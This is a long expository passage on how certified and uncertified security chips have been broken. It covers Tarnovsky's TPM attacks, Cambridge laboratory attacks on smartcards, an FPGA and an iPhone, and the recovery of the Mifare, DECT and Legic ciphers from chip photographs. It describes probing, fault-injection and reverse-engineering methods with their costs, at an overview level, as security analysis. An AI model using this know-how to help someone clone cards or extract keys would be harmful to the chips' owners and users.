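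Nobody reported which revision of the chip Tarnovsky opened, and he could have bought his chips well before November 2009. His July 2009 slides, *What The Hell Is Inside There?*, already list the SLE66PE among the chips he had found in current products. Any certified version of the SLE66CLX360PE that he could have bought was probably also assessed at AVA_VLA.4, because BSI used that level from the first certificate to the 2009 renewal.

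TÜV Informationstechnik evaluated both products. It finished with the TPM on 14 October 2009 and with the smartcard chips on 10 November, when Tarnovsky must have been well into his project. For the smartcard chips, the laboratory mostly reassessed its results from 2008, when it had used "highly sophisticated equipment" to test physical tampering, and then tried some additional attacks. For the TPM's side-channel and laser tests, BSI lists an oscilloscope, laser equipment, analysis software and a standard PC. It lists neither a FIB nor a probing station, although it credits the TPM with resisting physical probing. BSI reports that no attack of moderate potential succeeded against the TPM. An attack like Tarnovsky's would be consistent with that result if the laboratory judged that it would need more than moderate potential.

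The chip family stayed certified after the talk. The November 2009 certificate remained valid until 1 September 2019, according to sec-certs, and four French certification reports from 2011 refer to it. This suggests that companies were still certifying products built on these chips a year after Tarnovsky described how to open one.

### What Tarnovsky showed and what he claimed

Tarnovsky explained the method to his audience and showed them code from the chip. Joe Grand, a hardware security specialist who watched the presentation, told Robertson that the work was a huge advance and that chip companies should take it seriously. Jeff Moss called the finding "amazing", though as the founder of Black Hat he had an interest in the conference's success. Infineon's response is better evidence that the attack worked. Tarnovsky had sent the company video and code, and it publicly discussed how much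 the attack mattered but did not deny that he had got in.

His statements about how much he had extracted are less clear. Redmondmag reports that he had accessed "almost all" of a TPM's code. It also quotes him as saying he could get "all the keys and secrets on the chips", which is a claim about what he could do, not a report of what he had done. He also said he still had unanswered questions about how the chip worked. The reports do not describe him taking a TPM from a working computer and decrypting its disk, which would have tested the whole attack as a thief would use it.

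Tarnovsky told Robertson that the technique would work on every Infineon chip based on the same design, including chips in satellite television equipment, the Xbox 360 games console and smartphones. Part of this claim is well supported. BSI says that the SLE66CLX360PE and the larger and smaller versions on the November 2009 certificate have identical hardware, with memory blocked on the smaller ones, so a map of one shield should fit them all. Redmondmag also reports that Tarnovsky had read data from the licensing chips in Xbox 360 products. An attacker would have to draw a new map for chips in the family with a different layout, even if the general method still worked. Tarnovsky believed that other makers' chips were vulnerable too but told Wilson that he had not tried them.

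Two weeks later, Security Magazine's *Identity Card Chip Vulnerable Claims Black Hat Speaker* (2010) reported his warning that customers should be "absolutely" worried. He said that the latest electronic passports used the chip and that the British government had certified Infineon's chips for classified devices. Both statements have a basis. Certified passport products such as TCOS Passport 2.0 ran on the SLE66CLX800PE, and Electronic Specifier reported that Britain had approved the SLB 9635 TPM for data classified as RESTRICTED, a low level. However, he did not report extracting a key from a passport or a government computer.

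No full paper accompanied the talk. The slides are a general checklist for attacking secure processors, with no map of the Infineon shield, no measurements and no extracted data. Another laboratory could not use them to repeat the attack or check the claim of six or seven hours. Tarnovsky had a commercial reason to withhold the details, since Flylogic sold reports explaining how an attack on a chip worked and how complex it was. That business also gave him a reason to make the result sound as broad as possible.

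### How the maker and the standards body replied

Tarnovsky said Infineon told him that what he had done was impossible, then stopped replying after he sent the video and code. Publicly, Infineon told Robertson that it had known during testing that such an attack was possible, but that independent tests had found it would take so much skill that it was unlikely to affect many users. Joerg Borchert, a vice president in its chip card and security division, said, "The risk is manageable, and you are just attacking one computer".

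The statement that Infineon knew of the risk is compatible with the TPM's certificate, which covers only attackers of up to moderate potential. It is harder to reconcile with the company's advertising, since Infineon had assured customers in a press release about EAL5+ certification that the tests took full account of "all attack scenarios of practical relevance to chip cards". The two statements are consistent only if Infineon considered this attack irrelevant in practice, and a customer reading the press release could not have known that the company had made that judgement.

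Tarnovsky, an experienced specialist, needed months for the first attack but less than a day for the second, so Borchert's point about skill is stronger for the first. But Tarnovsky published neither a paper nor the kind of script that the certification schemes assume. This supports Infineon's position, because in practice repeating the attack still took great skill for everyone except him and anyone he chose to teach.

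Whether an attacker gets "just one computer" depends on what the chip protects. The phrase is fair for a TPM that guards one laptop's disk key, but it may not reassure the laptop's owner, since protecting the data on a stolen machine is a main reason to use a TPM for disk encryption. Borchert accepted that the contents could be very valuable, but said that managing this was not Infineon's task.

His description is wrong for other uses of the same chips. If all the chips share a secret, breaking one can be enough for a company that makes unlicensed Xbox accessories or pirate television cards. All TPMs of the same version also have the same program code, which an attacker could search for a flaw to use against unopened chips, though the reports on Tarnovsky's talk mention no such flaw.

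The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that sets the TPM standard, called the attack "exceedingly difficult to replicate in a real-world environment". It added that it had never claimed a physical attack was impossible for someone with enough time, equipment, knowledge and money. That caveat is reasonable and matches the level of assurance in an AVA_VAN.4 certificate. But the phrase "real-world environment" suggests that the setting is an obstacle, when an attacker who has stolen the computer can do everything else in a laboratory. The attack is difficult because of the skill and machines it requires, which a well-funded organisation can obtain. Charette guessed that government security agencies had already done the same or soon would, though he offered no evidence.

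The group also defended TPMs as the most cost-effective way to secure a PC, and Borchert said a computer with one was better off than an unprotected computer without encryption. Tarnovsky's results contradict neither claim, because an ordinary laptop thief would not spend $200,000, or even a day on a FIB. In June 2010 Infineon (2010) announced a certificate for a newer family, the SLE 78, too soon after the talk for the design to have been a response to it.

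### The STMicroelectronics talk of 2012

Two years later, Tarnovsky turned to a TPM from another manufacturer, STMicroelectronics. He gave a talk on a module from its ST19 family on 27 July 2012 at DEF CON 20, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. In the abstract, *Attacking TPM Part 2* (2012), he describes a "die-level analysis", meaning work on the bare chip, and promises to show once more how insecure these devices are. The exact model is unclear from the abstract, which has ST19WP18 in the title and ST19WL18P in the text.

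In 2010 Tarnovsky had only expected his approach to work on other makers' chips, but the talk shows that by 2012 he had applied it to one of them. The talk's abstract does not list the defences he got past or the data he extracted, and it gives no time or cost. The figures of six months, $200,000 and six or seven hours therefore apply only to the Infineon chip.

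## Attacks from the Cambridge Computer Laboratory, 1996 to 2018

Tarnovsky kept most of his method private, so outsiders cannot check his figures of six months and $200,000. Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory published their attacks, usually with a list of equipment and often with prices. Ross Anderson led the work, and Markus Kuhn and later Sergei Skorobogatov carried out most of the attacks. Their targets included smartcards, ordinary microcontrollers, a programmable chip sold to the military, a phone and a security module for banks. Of these, they cite a top-level certificate only for the bank module, IBM's 4758, and they never broke its hardware.

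### Thirty dollars and a student laboratory

In 1986, when Anderson worked for a bank, a salesman assured him that smartcards were secure because the machinery to make them cost $20 million. According to Anderson's chapter *Tamper Resistance*, industry executives later told him that, until about 1995, no customer would pay for serious security. Until then, card makers relied on small chips, secret designs and the scarcity of test equipment.

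In their 1996 paper, also called *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson and Kuhn exposed a working smartcard processor with $30 of supplies from a pharmacy. Acid dissolved the resin over the chip but left the circuit working and its memory intact. The method required only school chemistry, and several undergraduates reported on a mailing list for amateur card hackers that it had worked for them too.

The $30 only paid for exposing the chip. To read it, an attacker also needed probes or better equipment. According to a summary of Kuhn's conference talk on *Tamper Resistance*, he estimated that up to $50,000 could buy a microprobing workstation and a laser cutter, and up to $1 million could buy electron-beam testing and a focused ion beam (FIB). He estimated that automatically reconstructing a chip's circuit diagram would cost more than $1 million.

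A team at the Cavendish Laboratory, Cambridge's physics department, had already built a system for reconstructing a chip's circuit automatically. They etched the chip away one layer at a time, imaged each layer and used software to turn the images into a circuit diagram. They usually needed about six samples of a chip to get the diagram right, and they mapped the Intel 80386, a PC processor, in two weeks. The result shows that a complicated layout delayed an attacker only briefly, though it is not evidence about shields or sensors, because the 80386 was not a security product. It also shows that an attacker needed access to a laboratory more than the money to equip one. Anderson and Kuhn counted several hundred professionally equipped semiconductor laboratories worldwide, some of them in universities, and knew of amateurs who had used one for a student project.

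The best-defended chip in their paper was the DS5002FP from Dallas Semiconductor, which payment terminals and pay-TV systems used. A European signals security agency had endorsed chips of this series as the most secure processors on general sale, but Anderson and Kuhn mention no certificate. The chip kept its program and data in a separate ordinary memory chip, encrypted under a key unique to each device. The key stayed in a battery-backed register that an alarm could erase, and one version had a protective metal layer on top.

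Kuhn intercepted the lines between the processor and its external memory, leaving the key and the metal layer alone. He fed the processor encrypted instructions by trial and error and watched how it reacted. The chip encrypted data one byte at a time, and a byte has only 256 possible values, so he had 65,536 combinations of two bytes to try. At over 300 attempts a second, a complete search took less than four minutes. A stronger cipher working on the same small blocks would not have stopped him. From each recognisable reaction, he learned how the chip encrypted a particular instruction at a particular address. Eventually he could write a short encrypted program that made the processor output its entire memory.

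Kuhn's attack took under three months in a student hardware laboratory at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg, and the special parts cost about $300. He extracted all the secrets of some pay-TV systems and opened a code lock that BSI, the German certification body, had supplied as a challenge.

This attack would score 18 points on the current European scale, assuming a proficient attacker then needed up to a day for each further device. That is in the "basic" band, and a chip needs 31 to pass at AVA_VAN.5. Identification would contribute 11 points because it took over a month of an expert's time with standard equipment and public information, and exploitation would add 7. The signals agency had presumably judged the chip by its visible defences, and Kuhn had bypassed all of them.

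### The probing bench of 1999

Kuhn and Oliver Kömmerling, who ran a security research firm in Germany, described the typical laboratory of a smartcard pirate. They did not say whether any of the cards that pirates had broken were certified.

A new microprobing workstation cost from tens of thousands of dollars to over $100,000. Kömmerling and Kuhn thought a patient attacker could assemble the necessary tools for under $10,000 by buying a used microscope and building the arms that position the needles. Most cards had only two layers of metal wiring, so these tools were enough. Chips with more layers required a focused ion beam (FIB) workstation. Anderson and Kuhn had reported a price of several million dollars three years earlier, but a new one now cost less than $500,000, and companies rented time on theirs for a few hundred dollars an hour.

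Several of the defences they examined failed because of careless design. On one STMicroelectronics card chip, the bus wires continued a few micrometres past the edge of the shield, where a needle could reach them. When somebody broke a shield, the chip only set a warning flag and relied on the card's software to erase the data, but attackers commonly began by disabling the part of the processor that the software needed to run properly. Some programmers made the card check its whole memory for tampering at every start. This sent all of the memory across the bus, where anyone with a probe could record it.

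Kömmerling and Kuhn wanted defences that an attacker could not remove without stopping the chip. They proposed a low-frequency sensor that the chip must trigger each time it starts, so that a chip whose sensor doesn't work never runs. They also proposed an address counter that could cover only 127 bytes before the program had to jump, because attackers had forced processors to step through every memory address in turn. Finally, they suggested placing each chip's test circuitry on the neighbouring chip's part of the silicon wafer, so that sawing the chips apart would destroy the connections.

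Their randomised clock was meant to prevent fault injection and power analysis, which require an attacker to know when a particular instruction will run. The chip uses only about a quarter of the external clock cycles, chosen at random. After 1,000 external cycles it has used 250 on average, with a standard deviation of about 8. They calculated that the number falls between 200 and 300 with a probability of more than 1 − 10⁻⁹. The designer can therefore rely on the chip to finish on time even though an attacker has to guess when a given instruction will run.

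Within three years many chipmakers had introduced randomised clocks, according to Skorobogatov and Anderson. The paper was only partly responsible, since Kocher's announcement of power analysis in 1998 had also given chipmakers an urgent reason to do so.

### Light and leftover charge

Cheap non-invasive attacks were becoming harder and probing was becoming more expensive, so the Cambridge researchers looked for a method in between. In *Optical Fault Induction Attacks* (2002), Skorobogatov and Anderson used a $30 second-hand flashgun and an $8 laser pointer. They taped the flashgun to the microscope of a probing station, narrowed its beam with aluminium foil and aimed it at the working memory of a PIC16F84, a common microcontroller made by Microchip. They could set any chosen bit to 0 or 1.

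The PIC16F84 was not a secure microcontroller, and the evidence about smartcards was weaker. Skorobogatov and Anderson wrote that they understood the technique to work against at least one smartcard then on sale, where a single well-timed fault could reveal a signing key. They withheld the details, citing American copyright law.

They also delayed their announcement until they could offer a defence, a chip design that represents each bit with a pair of wires, one high and one low. If a fault drives both wires high, the chip treats this as an alarm and normally resets. They argued that shields and bus encryption were not enough, because an attacker could shine an infrared laser through the back of the chip or target the processor's own registers.

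This attack changed certification more than any of the group's others. Anderson reports that optical fault injection is now a standard security test, and the laboratory that tested Infineon's TPM in 2009 had laser equipment for it. The original flashgun was not useful for long. Guillen, Gruber and De Santis (2017) list flashguns as suitable for older chips and lasers for newer ones, and put the price of a complete commercial station at up to €150,000. By about 2007 smartcard chips typically had seven metal layers, which blocked light from the front, so attackers moved to the back. Researchers have since caused faults in chips with 28-nanometre features, while most smartcards in 2019 still used features of about 90 nanometres.

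Skorobogatov next tested the common assumption that a device can protect its secrets by erasing them. Flash memory stores each bit as electric charge, and *Data Remanence in Flash Memory Devices* (2005) showed that some of this charge remains after erasure. On Microchip's PIC16F84A, he could still detect traces of earlier data after 100 erasures.

Stealing data from a locked chip is harder than detecting a trace, because the attacker must also remove the lock. On this chip, an attacker could start an erase that removed the lock and stop it before it had completely cleared the memory. Skorobogatov used a laser pointer mounted on a microscope and reliably recovered the data after an erase that lasted less than 2 per cent of the normal time.

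The same approach failed against Atmel's ATmega8, a more modern microcontroller that clears its memory well before it releases the lock. Skorobogatov could recover data only from erases too short to unlock the chip. Neither microcontroller was a security product, so the difference came from ordinary design choices. Writing to every memory cell before erasing is also a simple remedy, because it makes the old data practically impossible to distinguish. Skorobogatov later described the problem as easy to defeat once designers know about it.

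### The ProASIC3 and the word "backdoor"

Anderson had advised the chipmaker Actel in 2001 on protecting the ProASIC3. The ProASIC3 is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that the buyer configures after manufacture, and the secret it protects is usually the buyer's design. Actel, which later became part of Microsemi, sold the chip for military and industrial use and advertised its design security as among the highest in the industry. Actel also said that nobody could read a design back out of the chip because it physically lacked a function for doing so.

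The first embarrassing attack came in 2009, when Skorobogatov used a detector sold to amateur astronomers to read the chip's encryption keys from the faint light that transistors emit when they switch. Anderson took this as a reminder of how hard it is to block attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Skorobogatov and Woods then searched for hidden functions in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (2012). Chris Woods worked for Quo Vadis Labs, a London company that owned the measuring technique they used. They sent undocumented commands to the chip's test port and studied its power consumption as it responded. One command required a 128-bit key. With the right key, they could read out the buyer's design, despite Actel's statement, and reprogram protected parts of the chip.

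Extracting the key was the difficult part. Two weeks of conventional power analysis failed to recover a single bit of a similarly protected passcode, and Skorobogatov and Woods estimated that a complete key would take about 2,000 years. Their technique used purpose-built analogue circuits to remove noise before recording the signal, and found the key in about a day. The full scan of the chip took two weeks. Skorobogatov writes on his web page, *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, that the components cost under $100, compared with $50,000 to $100,000 for a conventional setup.

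An early draft became public by accident on 28 May 2012, and blogs reported that Chinese manufacturers had planted backdoors in American chips. Skorobogatov replied that he and Woods had never claimed this. However, the mistake was easy to make because of an earlier letter to government officials. *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, by the security writer Schneier (2012), quotes the letter's description of an American military chip "manufactured in China" with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer".

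Microsemi denied that there was a deliberate backdoor. In eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, the company described an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis. It said it disabled this facility in every chip it shipped, and that once a customer had programmed a chip, only that customer's passcode could open the facility. SecurityWeek asked what type of device the researchers could have been working with if that was true.

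The researchers replied that a single key worked on every chip in the ProASIC3 family and three related families, Schneier reported. According to Evertiq, they also said that customers had to set a special fuse before their own passcode would protect the facility, and that the company did not tell customers this. Skorobogatov says Microsemi later reviewed the findings with the researchers and confirmed that they had found the factory test interface.

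Both sides therefore seem to agree that the interface exists. Skorobogatov and Woods use a dictionary definition of a backdoor as an undocumented way into a system, which requires no intent to spy. They found references to the interface in Actel's own design software, which is good evidence that the designers put it there on purpose but not that they intended sabotage. Two other findings matter more to a buyer than whether the interface is called a backdoor. The maker's claim that nobody could read the design back was false, and one extracted key could open several product families, which made this a class break.

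Some of their other claims need more caution. Slashdot's *Backdoor Found In China-Made US Military Chip?* pointed out at the time that nobody else had confirmed the finding and that Skorobogatov was trying to sell the scanning technology. Microsemi's reported confirmation covers the interface but not the speed of the technique. The researchers warned of a worm that could attack these chips over the internet, but they did not demonstrate a remote attack, which would need a network connection to the chip's test port.

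Nobody could patch the chips already in use. Microsemi advised worried customers to choose the highest security setting, which disables all passcodes. This setting appears to be the permanent lock that Skorobogatov and Woods say they defeated in minutes by fault injection. The company also said it had already licensed patented protections against power analysis for its next generation of chips.

### Copying a phone's memory

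In March 2016, FBI director James Comey demanded that Apple help unlock the San Bernardino gunman's iPhone 5c, claiming that the FBI could not get in otherwise. The bureau dismissed a proposal to copy the phone's memory, but Skorobogatov had a working version of that attack by August.

The phone encrypted its storage with a key burned into its main processor, which an attacker can only read by destroying the processor. According to Anderson, Skorobogatov avoided this problem by removing the separate memory chip, copying its contents and letting the phone check about six PIN guesses at a time. Before the phone reached its limit of ten, he restored the original contents, which erased the record of failed guesses. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities, so trying them all would take at most about 1,700 restorations.

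This attack did not extract the burned-in key. It worked because the phone stored its count of wrong guesses in memory outside the protected chip and could not detect when someone had restored an older copy. The FBI had by then bought access from an outside company, so the demonstration came too late to affect the case, but it showed that Comey had been wrong about what was possible.

In the same year, Franck Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods used a scanning electron microscope to read flash memory cells directly, without running the chip. Anderson reports that the method can recover the 256 kilobytes in a typical smartcard with about half a dozen wrong bits. Skorobogatov later used it on an insulin pump, on behalf of a charity that wanted to let diabetics control their own treatment. If a chip encrypts its memory, the attacker still has to work out the encryption.

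### Opening a chip while its battery runs

Skorobogatov (2018), in *Is Hardware Security prepared for unexpected discoveries?*, tested the idea that a secret erased when the power fails is safe from a microscope that reads unpowered chips. The test used the Vasco Digipass 270, a pocket device that generates login codes for customers of banks and other services. Its key is stored in battery-powered memory and is lost if the power is interrupted for more than a few seconds. According to Skorobogatov, people commonly believed that nobody could open a chip while it was powered.

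He masked the circuit board with tape, dissolved the resin over the chip with acid while the battery stayed connected, and found that the device still worked normally. He did not report reading the key, which would have required probing the live chip and possibly using a FIB. He said a FIB could be rented for less than $100 an hour. The paper also describes how he extracted the full memory of a Hitachi smartcard chip with a laser cutter and a single probe. That chip dated from the early 2000s and was well over a decade old by then.

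Skorobogatov suggests that opening powered devices might have consequences for the security modules used by banks. Anderson goes somewhat further than the paper supports when he says the experiment shows that attackers can get at live circuits protected by wires in epoxy. The wires in the Digipass token's resin connected the chip to its circuit board, and nothing monitored them as an alarm. Skorobogatov contrasts the token with devices that have a tamper-resistant enclosure.

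### Why the IBM 4758 held

The IBM 4758 has such an enclosure. It was the first commercial product certified to level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140-1, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Level 3 is much weaker. Anderson says that experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack, sometimes with just a Swiss army knife. He and his students spent five years looking for an attack on the 4758's hardware and found none.

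IBM had learned from earlier designs. In one from the 1980s, the electronics were wrapped in fine wire and set in epoxy, and cutting the wire erased the keys. An attacker could slowly sandblast the epoxy until the wires showed, then bridge them. For the 4758, IBM printed four overlapping zigzag conductors into a plastic sheet and buried the sheet in a chemically similar material. The conductors are hard to find, so an attacker cannot easily plan bridges around them as Tarnovsky did on the Infineon chip.

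This membrane is useful because a battery keeps the alarms working when the module is unplugged, and the module can immediately wipe the memory that holds the keys. A smartcard's shield stops working when the card is unplugged. The Digipass had a battery but nothing to detect the acid.

Good modules also have to monitor temperature. The type of memory that holds the keys retains its contents without power for several seconds below about −20 °C, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. An attacker could freeze a module, cut off its power, break in and move the memory chips to another circuit. Skorobogatov (2018) describes the usual protection as an enclosure with temperature and intrusion sensors, which gives the device enough time to wipe the key.

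The 4758 also had room for side-channel protection that does not fit in a smartcard. A solid aluminium shield and a filter on the power supply kept signals from leaking out. IBM put the shield inside the membrane, so an attacker could not cut a slot in the metal without setting off the alarm.

These protections are expensive and can trigger by accident. Anderson puts the price of the 4758's successor at $2,000 and that of a smartcard at $2. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, so normal shipping can destroy a module that erases itself when frozen, and some of the modules the group bought on eBay did not work when they arrived.

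The successful attack went through the banking application, which leaked PINs and keys in response to permitted commands. Many of the application's flaws came from commands that IBM had kept for compatibility with older equipment. Visa later required new operations for its payment network, which introduced further weaknesses across security modules in general, and most competing products were worse than IBM's. The module's operating system, which IBM had formally verified, did not fail. The certificate covered only the hardware, but a buyer in 2001 could easily have read "level 4" as applying to the whole product, including the banking application.

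One group's failure to break a device is weaker evidence about its security than a successful break. Anderson does not say how many hours or modules the group spent on the hardware, and having a route through the software gave it less reason to continue. Still, the group broke most of the other products it tried.

### Small budgets and the targets they reached

The low prices in these papers are mostly for parts. The $38 for a flashgun and a laser pointer excludes the probing station, and the $300 for the Dallas attack excludes Kuhn's time. At a salary of $100,000 a year, three months of work would cost about $25,000, about 80 times as much as the parts. The Cambridge group could manage with a small equipment budget because it already had a laboratory and specialists in mathematics, physics, software and banking, and friendly manufacturers gave it competitors' products to break.

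Anderson's estimates show how the effort needed to attack smartcards changed. In 2001 he knew of no technology that could make a smartcard resist a skilled and determined attacker. In the second edition of his textbook, in 2007, he warned attackers to expect a year's delay and a budget of over a million dollars, with no certainty of success. In the 2020 edition he forecast that the cost of cloning a card would fall through the tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps into the thousands, because test equipment was improving faster than the chips.

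Most of the cheapest successful attacks were on ordinary chips. Skorobogatov says he tested chips from 33 manufacturers, including some smartcards and secure memories, and found most of them vulnerable. But the models he names as vulnerable to low-cost attacks are mainly general-purpose microcontrollers and programmable logic. The price of breaking a microcontroller like the PIC16F84 is therefore a poor estimate of the price of breaking a chip certified at AVA_VAN.5.

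The Cambridge papers contain few attacks on certified chips, but this does not show that the chips are safe. Researchers can have legal reasons to withhold results on commercial smartcards, as Skorobogatov and Anderson did in 2002. A certificate may also not cover the chip itself. Anderson mentions a smartcard whose Common Criteria level 6 evaluation covered its operating system but not the chip underneath, which had almost no protection against probing needles.

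He also reports that almost none of the actual attacks on smartcards used inside information, and that most began with a card bought at retail. This is a reason to discount the points that certification scores give for a developer's secrecy, which made up 6 of the 26 points in Thiebeauld's example. However, an attacker without the confidential documents would probably need more time.

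## Recovering secret ciphers from photographs of chips

Attackers who lack a developer's confidential documents can recover some of the same information from the chip itself, because the wiring determines how the chip computes. If a maker builds a secret cipher into the circuit, anyone who photographs the circuit in enough detail can work out the cipher. Between December 2007 and December 2009, a small group of researchers announced that they had done this for three widely used products: the Mifare Classic contactless card, DECT cordless phones and the Legic Prime access card.

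A cipher scrambles data using a procedure, called the algorithm, and a number, called the key. The key can differ from chip to chip. A chip usually stores it as electric charge, which an ordinary microscope does not show, so an attacker who wants the key generally has to keep the chip intact, and often running. The algorithm is built into the shapes of the transistors and wires, which an attacker can photograph on ruined samples, as Tarnovsky did. Every chip of the same design uses the same algorithm, so an attacker has to recover it only once.

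Shields and sensors do little to prevent someone from recovering a cipher from photographs of a chip. In their paper on the Mifare Classic, *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, Nohl, Evans and colleagues accept that tamper-proofing can protect keys but point out that the circuit's structure always survives. Starbug and Nohl (2008), in *Hardware Reverse Engineering*, make the same point about protective meshes and self-destructing chips.

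A cipher with a sound algorithm and a long enough key stays secure even when its design becomes public. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a cipher must not depend on keeping its design secret, and the designers of AES published their algorithm. The secret ciphers in all three of these products were weak.

### What secrecy did for the Mifare Classic

Philips, whose chip division later became NXP, began selling the Mifare Classic in 1994, and more than a billion had shipped by 2008. London's Oyster card and hundreds of other transport systems used the chip, according to Schneier (2008) in *Why Being Open about Security Makes Us All Safer in the Long Run*, and many buildings used it for entry cards. Slides by Nohl, Starbug and Plötz (2007) quote Philips advertising "approved authentication" and "advanced security levels". However, the chip never went through a Common Criteria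 evaluation, so its failure is not evidence against certificates.

The chip cost about €0.50 in small quantities, and cards with longer keys and established ciphers cost at least twice as much. The chip's cipher, Crypto-1, had a 48-bit key, which allows about 281 trillion possibilities. That was already too few, because in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had built a machine that could search 256 times as many keys.

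Keeping the cipher secret made its short key look adequate. An attacker who doesn't know the cipher has to try each key on the card itself, at a little over a millisecond per attempt, and would need roughly 9,000 years to try them all. Knowing the cipher lets the attacker test keys on faster hardware, and on as many machines as they can afford.

### From photographs to a cipher

Karsten Nohl and David Evans worked at the University of Virginia, and Starbug (a pseudonym) and Henryk Plötz belonged to the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers. They dissolved the plastic of some cards to free the chips, each about one square millimetre, and polished them down layer by layer. Each chip had six layers, with the transistors at the bottom.

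The main difficulty was tilt, because a chip held slightly askew loses parts of several layers at once. The group set each chip in a block of plastic to hold it steadier and accepted that some tilt would remain. They took several sets of pictures and used panorama photography software to assemble a complete image of each layer.

They used a standard optical microscope at 500 times magnification. Starbug and Nohl say that such a microscope costs under $1,000 and that most laboratories have one. A confocal microscope, which shows each layer in a different colour, makes the work easier but costs over $10,000.

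Chip designers assemble their circuits from a library of standard gates, each performing one simple logical operation. The Mifare chip had several thousand gates but only about 70 types. The researchers marked an example of each type, and their software found the other copies, including rotated and mirrored ones. It searched for large gates first because some of them contain smaller gates. Searching the whole chip took less than ten minutes. The researchers still had to work out by hand what each type did, but only for about 70 types instead of several thousand gates.

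Nohl and colleagues needed to understand only part of the chip. The cryptography took up less than a tenth of the gates, and they could predict roughly what it would look like. A cipher with a 48-bit key needs a register that holds at least 48 bits, and this kind of cipher also needs a number of XOR gates, which output 1 when two bits differ. They also looked near the edges of the chip for blocks with few connections to the rest. They found the register and the XOR gates in one corner, next to a circuit with an output but no input, which they took for the random number generator.

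Tracing the wires was the slowest part. The researchers followed the cipher's roughly 1,500 connections by hand and made mistakes, which they caught with repeated checks and statistical tests, such as testing whether parts of the cipher produced ones and zeros equally often. They later wrote software that correctly identified over 95 per cent of the metal connections in early trials.

The group needed more than the photographs because they had not reconstructed the control circuitry, so they did not know in what order the key and the card's identity number entered the cipher. Even a complete circuit diagram would not have shown what data the memory cells held. They experimented with a working card and reader, changing bits of the key and the identity number together and noting which combinations still passed authentication. The results showed the order of the inputs and separately confirmed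 the layout of the register.

Nohl and colleagues found no added obfuscation or tamper-proofing on the chip. They do not report how many hours the project took, and their low equipment price, like the Cambridge group's, excludes labor.

### The weaknesses they found

After recovering the cipher, the group programmed it into 64 FPGAs, which could try every possible key in under 50 minutes. In 2007, they had estimated that a $100 device would need about a week.

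Other methods took less work than trying every key. When a card and a reader authenticate each other, they exchange random numbers so that nobody can reuse a recording of an earlier session. The Mifare card's numbers were only 16 bits long and depended only on how long the card had been powered, and the sequence repeated every 0.6 seconds. By controlling the timing, the researchers made the card produce the same number every time. They found a similar fault in NXP's reader chip.

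The cipher also combined the key with the card's identity number too simply. For any key and identity number, exactly one other key would produce the same result with a different card's number. An attacker could therefore compute a table of keys for a single identity number and use it against every card. A full table would fill 1,500 terabytes, but a compressed version, called a rainbow table, needs only a few terabytes and yields a key within minutes. The attacker has to compute the table only once, which could make even bus tickets worth attacking.

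Nohl and colleagues estimated that NXP could have fixed the flaws in the random numbers and in the mixing of key and identity number without extra hardware. A published cipher called TEA would have needed about twice the chip area and taken ten times as long to run, but they thought it would still have been fast enough for most uses of the card. Philips had kept the design from outside reviewers, who might have suggested these changes.

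The group withheld one part of Crypto-1, the function that produces its output. By March 2008, researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen had recovered the complete cipher by studying the messages between cards and readers, without opening a chip. The university's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* acknowledges that the December 2007 talk contributed to the researchers' understanding. Courtois reports in *The Dark Side of Security by Obscurity* that the Nijmegen attack breaks the cipher in as little as 0.1 seconds in favourable conditions.

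### DECT phones and Legic Prime

Imaging played a smaller part in the other two cases. One was the cipher for DECT, the cordless telephone standard. Makers were shipping 90 million new DECT handsets a year. In *Cryptanalysis of the DECT Standard Cipher*, Nohl, Tews and Weinmann began with a patent that gave the cipher's general structure, including its register lengths and the number of mixing rounds before use, but not the exact wiring or the function that produced the output.

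The researchers got most of the missing details from software. A phone chipset made by National Semiconductor had instructions for loading any internal state into the cipher and reading it back, so they could change one bit at a time and observe the effect. At the same time, they recovered the cipher from photographs of the silicon, using the Mifare method and tracing about 2,000 connections. Either method could apparently have exposed the design.

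The DECT cipher performs only 40 mixing rounds before use, compared with 100 in A5/1, a cipher for mobile phones. This let Nohl and colleagues recover a key on a PC within hours. The attacker first has to collect many samples encrypted under the same key. In simulations, the attack succeeded 1 per cent of the time with 16,384 samples, 48 per cent with 32,768 and 95 per cent with 49,152. Eavesdropping was often easier than this, because many DECT phones let an attacker switch the encryption off.

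Legic Prime cards, on sale since 1992 (Plötz and Nohl, *Legic Prime*, 2010), opened doors at military sites, power plants, hospitals and airports. The chip had only about 500 gates, and Plötz and Nohl, who already had tools from the Mifare project, reconstructed its entire digital circuit in two weeks (*Peeling Away Layers of an RFID Security System*). They worked out the rest of the system by recording and imitating radio messages, with help from a document that Legic had submitted for an international standard. The document was still online, although the standards body had rejected the application.

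Legic Prime turned out to have no secret keys. Every card disguised its messages with output from the same small generator, which repeated after 32,767 bits. An attacker could have recorded the whole sequence from a card in about 14 hours without seeing the circuit, so the photographs were helpful but not necessary.

The attack allowed more than copying individual cards. Legic organised its customers in a hierarchy, and the holder of a master token could create tokens for anyone lower down. Because no secret separated the levels, Plötz and Nohl could make a token that authorised an official reader to write cards for any customer's installation. This was a class break, affecting every site that used the product. Neither the DECT paper nor the Legic paper mentions a certificate.

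### NXP goes to court

NXP's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the company learned of the Mifare attack on 31 December 2007 and set up a task force. NXP developed countermeasures and offered them to customers who signed a non-disclosure agreement.

The Nijmegen researchers told the Dutch government and NXP about their results in March 2008 and planned to publish the details in October. They sent NXP the article in June (Radboud University Nijmegen, 2008), and in July NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop publication. Fred Rausch, an NXP director, said the company wanted to prevent large-scale cloning and had not had time to take extra security measures (DutchNews.nl, *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé*, 2008).

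On 18 July the court refused to ban publication. According to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*, the court reasoned that a ban would violate the researchers' freedom of expression, which a court may restrict only for a pressing and convincingly demonstrated social need. The judge also found that the university had acted with due care and that the public had an interest in knowing about the chip's defects. The court attributed any damage to NXP to "the production and sale of a chip that appears to have shortcomings", as quoted in TechRadar's *TFL responds to Oyster hack ruling*.

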